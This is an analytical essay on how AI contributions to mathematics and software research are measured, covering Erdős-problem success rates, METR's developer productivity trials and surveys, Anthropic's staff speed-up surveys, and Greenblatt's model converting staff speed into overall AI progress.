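In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was searching the literature with ChatGPT when it found a published solution to a problem that Bloom's site listed as open. Scientific American reports that he and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11 others. Sellke's announcement accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because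 GPT-5 had found references that already solved the problems. Weil later deleted the post.

Like the early claims about Mythos Preview, this one misdescribed a real contribution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI's collection of such cases, points out that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that somebody had already solved. A model that finds the old paper can save them that work. But anyone who counted these as ten new proofs would have badly overestimated GPT-5's ability to do new mathematics.

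Others who took more care also mistook solved problems for open ones. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution of an open Erdős problem, number 333. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Problem 397 had appeared on a Chinese contest paper in 2012, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Barreto and Price's next solution, to problem 728, held up.

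### One system, 700 problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran its research agent, Aletheia, on 700 problems that Bloom's site marked as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and checks them itself. Its checker accepted 212 answers, and human experts could clearly grade 200 of these.

| Definition of success | Problems | Share of 700 attempted | Share of 200 graded |
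|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own checker accepts the answer | 212 | 30.3% | |
| The answer is technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| It also answers the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| It is also new | 5 | 0.7% | 2.5% |

Fifty of the system's answers were technically correct but did not answer the question Erdős meant to ask, for example because careless wording allowed a trivial reading of the problem. That is almost four times the number that answered the intended question. The highest rate in the table is over 40 times the lowest, although every row describes the same run.

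Even the rate in the last row is uncertain. Feng and colleagues lowered their count of new solutions to five after they reclassified problem 935 as a rediscovery, and Quanta Magazine puts the number at four, or 0.6%. The rate would rise to 2.4% if all 12 answers without a clear grade were correct, new and addressed the intended problem.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) rightly objects to reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions that the system found in the literature and the 700 include problems that the site wrongly listed as open. A better success rate for new mathematics would be the four or five new solutions divided by the number of problems that were truly open, but nobody knows that number. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

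Checking failed answers also takes time. Experts had to grade 40 answers for every new solution, which is a full working week per solution if each answer took an hour. Feng and colleagues remark that evidence of AI "accelerating science" is often one-sided. An estimate of uplift that counts the time saved by five solutions should subtract the time people spent on the other 195 answers.

Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, wrote in a post that January that people whose AI makes no progress on a problem have little reason to say so, and that if they do, the news spreads less widely. He recommended *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record both failed and successful attempts. Based on it, he estimated that the true success rate on Erdős problems is "a percentage point or two". He noted that with more than 600 open problems, even that rate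 yields an impressive number of real contributions, though mostly to the easiest problems.

### Which problems count

Selection can also bias the denominator of a success rate. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collected open problems named in papers that had used AI, and found that 510 of 717 (71%) were fully resolved. The rate for whole lists is 1% or 2%. People mostly write a paper after an attempt has worked, so the 71% can't be used as the chance that a new attempt will succeed. The paper itself treats its results as evidence about the kinds of claims people make.

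Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve avoids this problem. It uses language models to write and improve programs that search for mathematical objects, such as an arrangement of points that satisfies an inequality with a good constant. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems, including those where it did badly. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on most of them and improved on it for several.

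Whether that is a high success rate depends on how matches with the best known construction are counted. A match isn't a discovery, but it would be unfair to call it a failure if the known construction is already the best possible. AlphaEvolve is also designed mainly for problems where a computer can score each attempt, so its record can't be compared with Aletheia's on the Erdős problems, most of which ask for a proof.

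The choice of problems matters just as much when the model stays nearly the same. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test on 68 open conjectures that Bloom picked as the most difficult and interesting. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

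A month later, GPT-6 Astra solved seven out of ten research problems in a test by First Proof (2026), a project that has experts grade AI proofs. A system that academics built on the model solved nine. But First Proof's organizers knew that each problem had a solution of at most 12 pages, and they accepted proofs in ordinary prose. Neither 3% nor 70% is the model's overall success rate in mathematics. An AI company's research probably includes both kinds of problem, with many tasks that somebody knows how to do and a few that may be impossible.

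Requiring proofs in Lean can make a model look weaker than it is. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A model could find a correct argument for one of the 68 conjectures and run out of money while translating it into Lean.

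### One attempt or many

Adamczewski and Bloom also let GPT-6 Astra try again, often with more money. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

About 7% of the roughly 200 completed attempts succeeded, but the chance of success varied widely between conjectures. The model solved two of them every time and never solved most of them. Another hundred attempts on problem 74 would raise the average without solving any new conjecture, so a report that mixes repeated attempts with attempts on different problems should make clear whether it is counting attempts or problems.

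The cost per success also depends on which attempts are counted. In the official run, the model disproved the conjecture in problem 74 for $218. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved conjecture. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solved. A company that announced only the $218 would be reporting one attempt accurately but omitting nearly all the money it spent to get a result.

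### Whether AI can, and how often it does

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

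Shrinking this result toward the average of other AI proofs would be a mistake, because shrinkage corrects for measurement error and a computer has checked every step of this proof. The proof would be just as correct if Claude had first failed on a thousand other famous problems. One verified proof is enough to show that AI can contribute to a result of this kind.

A proof checker can't determine how much Alpöge and Claude each contributed. By Alpöge's own account, quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. The proof also doesn't show how often such efforts succeed, since that depends on how many failed.

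OpenAI's November 2025 collection of GPT-5 cases is also good evidence that GPT-5 has helped researchers in particular ways, though OpenAI acknowledges that the cases are hand-picked. They include the ten Erdős problems, which the collection correctly describes as cases of finding published solutions. At the end of October 2025, Bloom's site listed 685 problems as open. Ten is 1.5% of 685, but that would be a success rate only if Sawhney and Sellke had searched equally hard for solutions to all 685.

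In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Tao said of AI's mathematical results that "Successes are announced and failures are not." He added that companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made, what these cost, how much mathematicians guided the model, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Checking the proof more carefully doesn't provide this information. In January, though, Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof for problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

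Uplift depends on how often AI succeeds. Suppose a company tries its AI on 100 problems, each of which would take a researcher 20 days, and people spend half a day checking each answer. If one answer is right, the company saves 20 days of work and spends 50 on checking, so it loses 30 days. With ten right answers it gains 150. An outsider who sees one verified solution can't tell these situations apart. (If a computer can do the checking, even the 1% success rate may be worthwhile.)

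### How quickly a success rate ages

The rates that people measured in early 2026 were soon out of date.

| Date in 2026 | Problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 700 marked open, tried by Aletheia | 5 new | 0.7% |
| May | 353 formal statements, tried by another DeepMind agent | 9 | 2.5% |
| September | Bloom's 68 conjectures, one attempt each by GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 3% |
| October 29 | The same 68, solved by anyone | 17 | 25% |

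These shares measure different things. The nine statements from May include variants and parts of problems, and by Adamczewski and Bloom's count, the agent unambiguously resolved only four problems. The latest count, from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, at any cost and after any number of attempts. Many came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs in October. So 25% is the share of the list that has been solved, not any model's success rate.

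Even so, a forecast based on the January rates would have been far too low. At 1% or 2%, a forecaster would have expected about one of Bloom's 68 conjectures to be solved, and probably fewer, because the early successes were mostly on easy problems and Bloom had chosen hard ones. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber before September. Within two months, people and AI systems had solved 17 more.

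The same model will also solve a smaller share of a list once people remove the easy problems from it. The number of open problems can mislead too. Between October 2025 and August 2026, that number fell only from 685 to 652 on Bloom's site, because the site grew by 112 problems while the number marked solved rose by 145. Some of those 145 problems had older solutions that people had only just found.

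Tests of public models lag further because companies can use their newest models before outsiders can test them. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture in May was not available to the public.

An old success rate is especially misleading when people use it to decide whether to believe a new model's unverified answers. Suppose a system's checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. If the system solves 1% of the problems it tries, an accepted answer has a 17% chance of being right. If its successor uses the same checker but solves 25%, the chance is 87%. A reader who kept using the old rate would dismiss the successor's accepted answers even though most of them are correct. When a proof is in Lean, readers don't need these rates to judge whether it is correct, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem and that nobody had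 solved it before.

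## METR's experiments on developers' speed with AI

Randomized trials can measure how much time AI saves without relying on reported successes. Participants list tasks they already intend to do, each task is randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and researchers compare the times. METR started two such trials with software developers in 2025. The first avoided most of the selection that inflates success stories. By the time of the second, many developers disliked working without AI so much that they declined to take part or withheld tasks, so its estimate of time saved was probably too low.

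### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial with 16 open-source developers. Their projects were mature and averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. On 136 tasks they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110 they had to work without generative AI. The tasks took two hours on average. Because the developers listed the tasks before the coin flip, they could not add a task after AI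 had done it well, or split one task into three to raise the task count.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for that. Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

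Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them. They warned that AI might well save time on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might save time even in the study's setting. The 19% slowdown was measured in one group of experts using early-2025 tools, so it doesn't show how AI affects developers' speed today.

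The findings about developers' beliefs have held up better. Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. The developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, but they misjudged how AI affected those times.

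The developers' estimate of the change in time was therefore 39 percentage points away from the measured change. Taking 20% less time means working 1.25 times as fast (1 / 0.80), and taking 19% more means working 0.84 times as fast (1 / 1.19). The developers thus overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.49 (1.25 / 0.84).

Selective reporting can't explain this gap, because the developers' overall estimate and the measured times both cover the whole set of tasks. The simple model of the winner's curse assumes that people understate the speedup as much as they overstate it, but these developers overstated it on average. Selecting only the most enthusiastic developers would have increased the overstatement further through the winner's curse.

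### The missing developers and tasks

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and over 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but warned that they were unreliable.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
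| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. But METR (2026) thinks AI probably did speed these developers up, and by more than it estimated.

One reason is that more developers refused to take part, because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Another is that 30% to 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. (The share of tasks they held back could be much smaller.) One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

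Suppose a developer has ten tasks and withholds two.

| | Tasks | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Total without AI | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 8 | 2 | 1.8 | 16 | 14.4 |
| Withheld | 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| All | 10 | | | 32 | 18.4 |

The trial measures only the submitted tasks and finds that AI cuts their time by 10%. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total time by 42.5%. Weighting each task equally, roughly as METR did in its analysis of the first trial, would put the cut at 30%. METR points out that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias. In this example, though, the missing fifth of the tasks accounts for most of the time saved.

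Randomization doesn't correct this selection bias, because developers choose which tasks to submit before the tasks are randomized. It makes the comparison fair only for the submitted tasks. Developers who refuse to participate cause the same kind of bias on a larger scale, because the trial loses all of their tasks.

Tasks can also drop out of the data after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose a developer has two identical sets of four tasks, which would take 1, 2, 3 and 10 hours without AI, and AI halves the time each task takes. With AI, the developer finishes the whole set, in an average of two hours per task. Without AI, the developer gives up on the ten-hour task and finishes the other three, also in an average of two hours. The trial would then show no time saved unless the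 analysis adjusted for task difficulty.

It is hard to say how much selection lowered METR's estimates, because developers withheld the tasks on which they *expected* AI to help most, and the first trial had shown how unreliable such expectations can be. If AI had cut the two withheld tasks in the table from 8 hours to 7.2, the trial's 10% would have been correct. Also, if AI does a 20-hour job in 2 hours, but nobody would have done that job by hand, it hasn't really saved 18 hours.

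Other changes make the two trials harder to compare. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some developers had also begun to work on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also reported that the quality of the finished work depended on whether they had used AI.

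Records of AI use have the opposite bias, toward overstating AI's benefit. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that Claude's chatbot raises overall productivity by about 17%. The estimate assumes that Claude cuts the time needed by 80% in the kinds of work for which people regularly use it, which make up about 11% of all work, weighted by wages. METR suspects that 17% is too high, because within each kind of work people bring Claude the particular jobs where it helps most. Developers kept those same jobs out of the trial. An analyst with both a trial and a set of transcripts therefore has some reason to expect the true effect to lie between the two estimates.

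METR considered several new experiment designs. If each developer used AI for all of their tasks or none of them, nobody would have a reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade them to take part. METR also considered giving everyone the same task, which it tried later in the year.

### Speed and value in a survey

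Surveys can include people who would never agree to a month without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Their median answers were that the same tasks would have taken 3x as long without AI, and that AI made their work between 1.4x and 2x as valuable to their team or managers.

METR asked about value in three ways: how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent working without AI would be needed to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. METR designed the first and third questions to get equivalent answers and was surprised that the answers differed. People evidently find it hard to estimate what they would have done without AI.

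The difference between speed and value should grow as AI improves. METR gives the example of an engineer who divides the day between documents and code changes. When AI makes the code changes twice as fast, the speed figure is only 6% higher than the value figure. When AI makes them five times as fast, the speed figure is 34% higher, at 3x compared with 2.24x.

Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiple of 2.5 in March 2027. METR thinks averages this high could be right but doubts them for several reasons. The developers in its first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, and the highest answers in the survey seemed exaggerated wherever METR could check them.

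METR's staff also gave lower answers about value than any other group METR examined. They knew about the 2025 trial and may have corrected their answers toward the truth, which is the explanation METR weakly favors. But they may instead have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps less.

Surveys have generally found larger gains than field experiments have. But most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better AI may explain part of the difference.

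METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. This is consistent with a large gain in value, but METR considers it weak evidence because it had to estimate the salaries with a language model, some answers exceeded a person's whole pay, and most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer. METR recommends that companies that survey their own staff, as Anthropic does, ask about value rather than speed, and preferably survey managers or productivity researchers instead of the people who do the work.

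### An older and a newer model on one task

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, so nobody had to give up AI. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 8 / 4.4, or 1.8x.

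This design removes the main causes of selection bias in the previous trial. Participants didn't choose what to work on, so they couldn't hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, and people who rely on AI had less reason to refuse to take part.

The pilot's 1.8x figure compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so it doesn't measure uplift over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be unaided on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast, assuming the two factors multiply. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down to 0.9 times their unaided speed, the figure for Fable 5 would be only about 1.6.

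It also describes a single task that suits AI well, because anyone can run the script and see whether it got faster. A choice of what to research can't be checked that way. METR counted only the time people spent actively working, so those hours can fall without the result arriving any sooner if the model works longer by itself.

The size of the speed-up also depends on when you measure it. Suppose people with the older model cut a script's running time to 60 minutes after four hours of work and to 58 minutes after eight, because the easy improvements come first. If people with the newer model reach 58 minutes after four hours, they count as twice as fast, although their script runs only two minutes faster at that point. The ratio for the same two models could be different if the work lasted two hours or two weeks.

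### Dividing by the 2025 error

One could correct today's self-reports by dividing them by 1.49, the factor by which developers in 2025 overestimated their speed. There is some support for this. When METR explained how it had presented the first trial, it called the evidence for the gap between belief and measurement stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. Even a measured effect close to zero would have been far from what developers believed. METR also expected the gap to appear in more settings than the slowdown.

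But there are several ways to correct a claim for this error, and they agree only for claims like the one in the original trial. One can divide the claimed speedup by 1.49 or subtract 39 percentage points from the claimed time saving. For a claimed speedup of 3x, dividing gives about 2x. The same claim is a time saving of 67%, and subtracting 39 points leaves 28%, which is a speedup of 1.4x.

| Claimed speed | Divided by 1.49 | Time saving reduced by 39 points |
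|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 0.84x | 0.84x |
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 3x | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| 10x | 6.7x | 2.0x |

For the survey's median answer of 3x, the choice of method matters about as much as the correction itself. Scaling the claimed *gain*, as one might with a replication ratio, would give nonsensical results. The developers believed they had gained 25% in speed but had lost 16%, so the ratio is −0.64. Multiplying by it would turn every claimed speed-up into a slowdown, and a claim of 3x into a negative speed.

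The 1.49 is uncertain. The trial's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, which puts the divisor between about 1.28 and 1.74 and reduces the 3x to between 2.4x and 1.7x. That range accounts only for chance within one study. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong, estimates how widely the results of repeated trials would range if their true effects varied as much as those of medical and economic trials do. The results could plausibly range from 55% less time to 193% more, even with no progress in AI. If developers in every such trial believed they had saved 20%, the divisor could be anywhere between 0.56 and 3.7, where a value below 1 means they underestimated AI's help.

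The tools have also changed since the trial. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who run experiments on what people can do with AI. The experts said that models change quickly, that users' skill changes with them, and that the meaning of working without AI is shifting. Only 44% of the developers in METR's first trial had used Cursor before it. Respondents to the 2026 survey had, on average, used AI for programming for 19 months and agents for seven.

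Experience could make people better judges of the time they save, and a very large saving is hard to mistake for a slowdown. If AI finishes a task in two hours that would take 20 by hand, a developer who guesses it would have taken 15 or 30 is still right that AI helped a lot. If estimates have become more accurate for these reasons, the old divisor is too large. But agents make time harder to judge, because a person may supervise several at once and forget the minutes spent checking each one.

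METR's trial measured experienced developers working on code they knew very well, whereas 37% of the survey's respondents were academics or PhD students. Researchers at Anthropic, where METR assessed the pace of research in October 2026, belong to neither group. Some people, possibly including METR's staff, have also lowered their own estimates after hearing about the 2025 result, so dividing their answers by 1.49 would correct the same error twice.

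The difference in tasks may matter most. The developers in the trial judged short tasks that they had listed in advance. Workers who say that AI makes them three times as fast may be thinking of the tasks they do now, many of which they took up because AI made them quick. The error in the developers' estimates doesn't include this overstatement, so a correction based on it would still overstate the value of the work.

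Dividing the lowest of the survey's medians for value, 1.4x, by the divisor gives 0.94x, which would mean that the typical respondent was getting less done with AI in early 2026 than without it. That is hard to believe, because developers in the later trial were probably already faster with AI, even though the trial lacked many of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

Comparing self-reports over time avoids the need for a divisor, because the exaggeration cancels out if people exaggerate by the same factor every year. The survey's estimates of value rose from 1.3x in March 2025 to 2x a year later, a factor of 1.5. In METR's trials, AI increased task time by 19% for the original group and later reduced it by 18% for the ten developers who returned, so speed with AI relative to working without it rose by a factor of about 1.45. The two figures are close, but the interval for the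 returning developers alone is consistent with anything from 1.1 to 1.9.

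## Anthropic's staff surveys of AI speed-up

METR's trials and surveys drew on people from many organizations. Anthropic asks its own staff how much its models speed them up and has published their answers several times.

| Date and model | Who answered | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, the Claude models then in use | 132 staff | 1.5x |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | Heavy users of Claude | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
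| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | 130 people from research teams | Median about 4x |

The 1.5x figure comes from a study in which Anthropic staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 also gave gains in percent, with a mean of 152%, so the average respondent claimed to be about 2.5 times as productive, not 1.5 times.

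In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked technical staff how productive they were with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI at all. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean on the order of 4x. Anthropic gave few other details at the time but released more soon afterward in its card for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's June essay describes what appears to be the same survey, in which staff compared how much they produced with Mythos Preview and with no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless.

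That last condition matters because it excludes work people took up only because AI made it easy. But "output" can still mean the amount of work rather than its value, and METR's respondents gave much higher answers for speed than for value.

Anthropic found the 4x figure plausible but expected the true one to be somewhat lower. The Decoder reports that Anthropic based this on METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

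### Averages, respondents and timing

Suppose five people report speed-ups of 1.5x, 2x, 2x, 4x and 20x. Their average speed-up is 2x if we use the median and 5.9x if we use the mean.

| Type of average | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.0x | The person in the middle |
| Harmonic mean | 2.5x | The group's speed-up if everyone has the same amount of work to finish |
| Geometric mean | 3.4x | The midpoint when answers are compared as ratios |
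| Arithmetic mean | 5.9x | The group's gain in output if everyone works the same hours |

If the person who answered 20x was really four times as fast, the arithmetic mean should have been 2.7x, so one exaggerated answer more than doubled it. The geometric mean should have been 2.5x instead of 3.4x, and the median would not change. In the Opus 4.6 survey, answers ranged from 1.3x to 8x. Leaving out one answer of 8x would lower the mean of the 16 answers from 2.5x to about 2.2x.

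Mixing different types of average also distorts comparisons between models. Dividing the 4x for Mythos Preview by the mean of 2.5x for Opus 4.6 suggests that the newer model made people about 60% more productive, while dividing the medians suggests that it made them twice as productive.

The choice of respondents can matter as much. If a fifth of a company's staff are heavy users who work three times as fast with AI, and everyone else works 1.5 times as fast, the average speed-up is 1.8x, but a survey of the heavy users alone would give 3x. Surveying heavy users probably raised the November 2025 figure. It can't easily explain the later increase, because the March poll covered research teams more broadly, which alone should have lowered the median.

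The March survey also came at most five weeks after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. People who have just received a better model may think of the tasks it sped up and overlook the ones that now limit them. For example, an engineer might spend 30 hours a week coding and 10 hours in meetings and reading. If a new model makes the coding ten times as fast, the same work takes 13 hours, a speed-up of 3.1x. In the first weeks the engineer may answer 10x, and only later notice how much of the week now goes to meetings. Early answers can also be too low if people haven't yet learned which tasks to give the model.

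### METR's review of the February survey

Anthropic also asked the 16 survey participants whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that no participant thought so. In its February risk report, it relied mainly on this answer to argue that the model could not automate research.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Sixteen people was a small sample, and METR's own trials had shown how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their work. METR also examined the questions, in which the lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have recorded 16 people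 who thought it unlikely.

The survey's framing may also have lowered the answers. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged these five people directly to clarify what they meant, and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But Anthropic did not follow up with the people who had given low answers, so nobody would have found out if one of them had misunderstood the question and answered too low. Anthropic's follow-up of claimed contributions from Mythos Preview was one-sided in the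 same way.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR dropped this objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. It based that judgment on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. It also objected that a model could greatly speed up research without replacing anyone. For example, AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results, while people only chose the direction.

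METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a blank where people could write any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to report how long respondents had used the model.

Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic didn't hold clarifying conversations this time, but suspected they would have lowered these numbers again. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz discusses a longer set of survey results on Mythos Preview. Staff gave the model almost even odds of managing ambiguous week-long tasks, and better odds if the task was clearly specified.

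These answers are compatible with a 4x speed-up, because a model that can't be left alone for a week may still let the person directing it produce several times as much.

### Greenblatt's objection to 4x

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research responded to the 4x figure in April 2026, before Anthropic had published the wording of the question. He objected that "productivity uplift" could refer to several quantities, and that 4x would be extraordinary if it meant serial labor acceleration. In that case, AI would help Anthropic as much as having its staff do everything four times as fast without AI.

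People may instead have reported how much longer their current work would take without AI. That estimate includes work they would never have done by hand. Anthropic's wording probably excluded extra projects, but not extra work within a project that someone would have taken on anyway.

The share of work done by AI can mislead in a similar way. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but that doesn't make the staff five times as fast, because they still have to decide what to build and then check the result.

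Greenblatt guessed that the serial labor acceleration from Mythos Preview was about 1.55x, up from about 1.3x with Opus 4.5. For research engineering alone, he guessed 1.75x. He also thought Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would put the acceleration closer to 1.5x than to 4x. He described his estimate as low-confidence and imprecise. It drew partly on conversations with Anthropic employees, and those willing to discuss uplift with an outside forecaster are also a selected group.

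To improve on the survey, he proposed asking employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means and are interested in forecasting AI. He cared more about their views than about an unbiased sample. This is reasonable if most of the error comes from respondents interpreting the questions differently. But staff who follow AI forecasting may share an opinion about how fast progress should be, and surveying more of them would not correct for that.

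Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower figure than the surveys. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, he estimated that coding models provided "a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. In the same month, the median respondent in the Opus 4.6 survey claimed a gain of 100%. Both figures could be right if Amodei meant the whole company's progress and the staff meant their own work. Comparing them requires converting one into the other.

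### From staff speed to overall progress

Greenblatt's conversion starts with progress in algorithms, meaning better methods for building and training models. Researchers need both their own labor and computing power for experiments, so he writes

algorithmic progress = (staff speed)^a × (computing power)^(1 − a)

Each quantity is a multiple of what it would be without AI. The exponents sum to 1, so doubling both staff speed and computing power doubles the rate of progress. The exponent a measures how much labor matters compared with computing power, and Greenblatt's best guess for it is 0.55. AI speeds up the staff but doesn't change the company's computing power, so if the staff work four times as fast, algorithms improve 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast.

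Part of AI progress comes from training models with more computing power, which faster researchers don't provide. Greenblatt attributes about a third of progress to this and two thirds to algorithms, so

overall progress = 2/3 × algorithmic progress + 1/3

If the staff are four times as fast, this gives about 1.75x. Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and they would change the result a lot.

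| Staff speed | Overall progress if a = 0.3 | If a = 0.55 | If a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.09x | 1.18x | 1.24x |
| 4x | 1.34x | 1.76x | 2.09x |
| 40x | 2.3x | 5.4x | 9.2x |
| **Staff speed needed for 2x overall** | 21x | 5.3x | 3.7x |

A true 4x speed-up would already have put Anthropic past its safety threshold of doubled progress if the exponent is 0.7, but would leave it far below that threshold if the exponent is 0.3.

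Anthropic's own estimate is more conservative than any column of this table: doubling overall progress in this way would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what its staff had reported. Greenblatt was very skeptical, since his formula gives 5.4x progress at that speed. He understood that under another public model, from the AI Futures Project, doubling progress would take a staff speed of about 8x.

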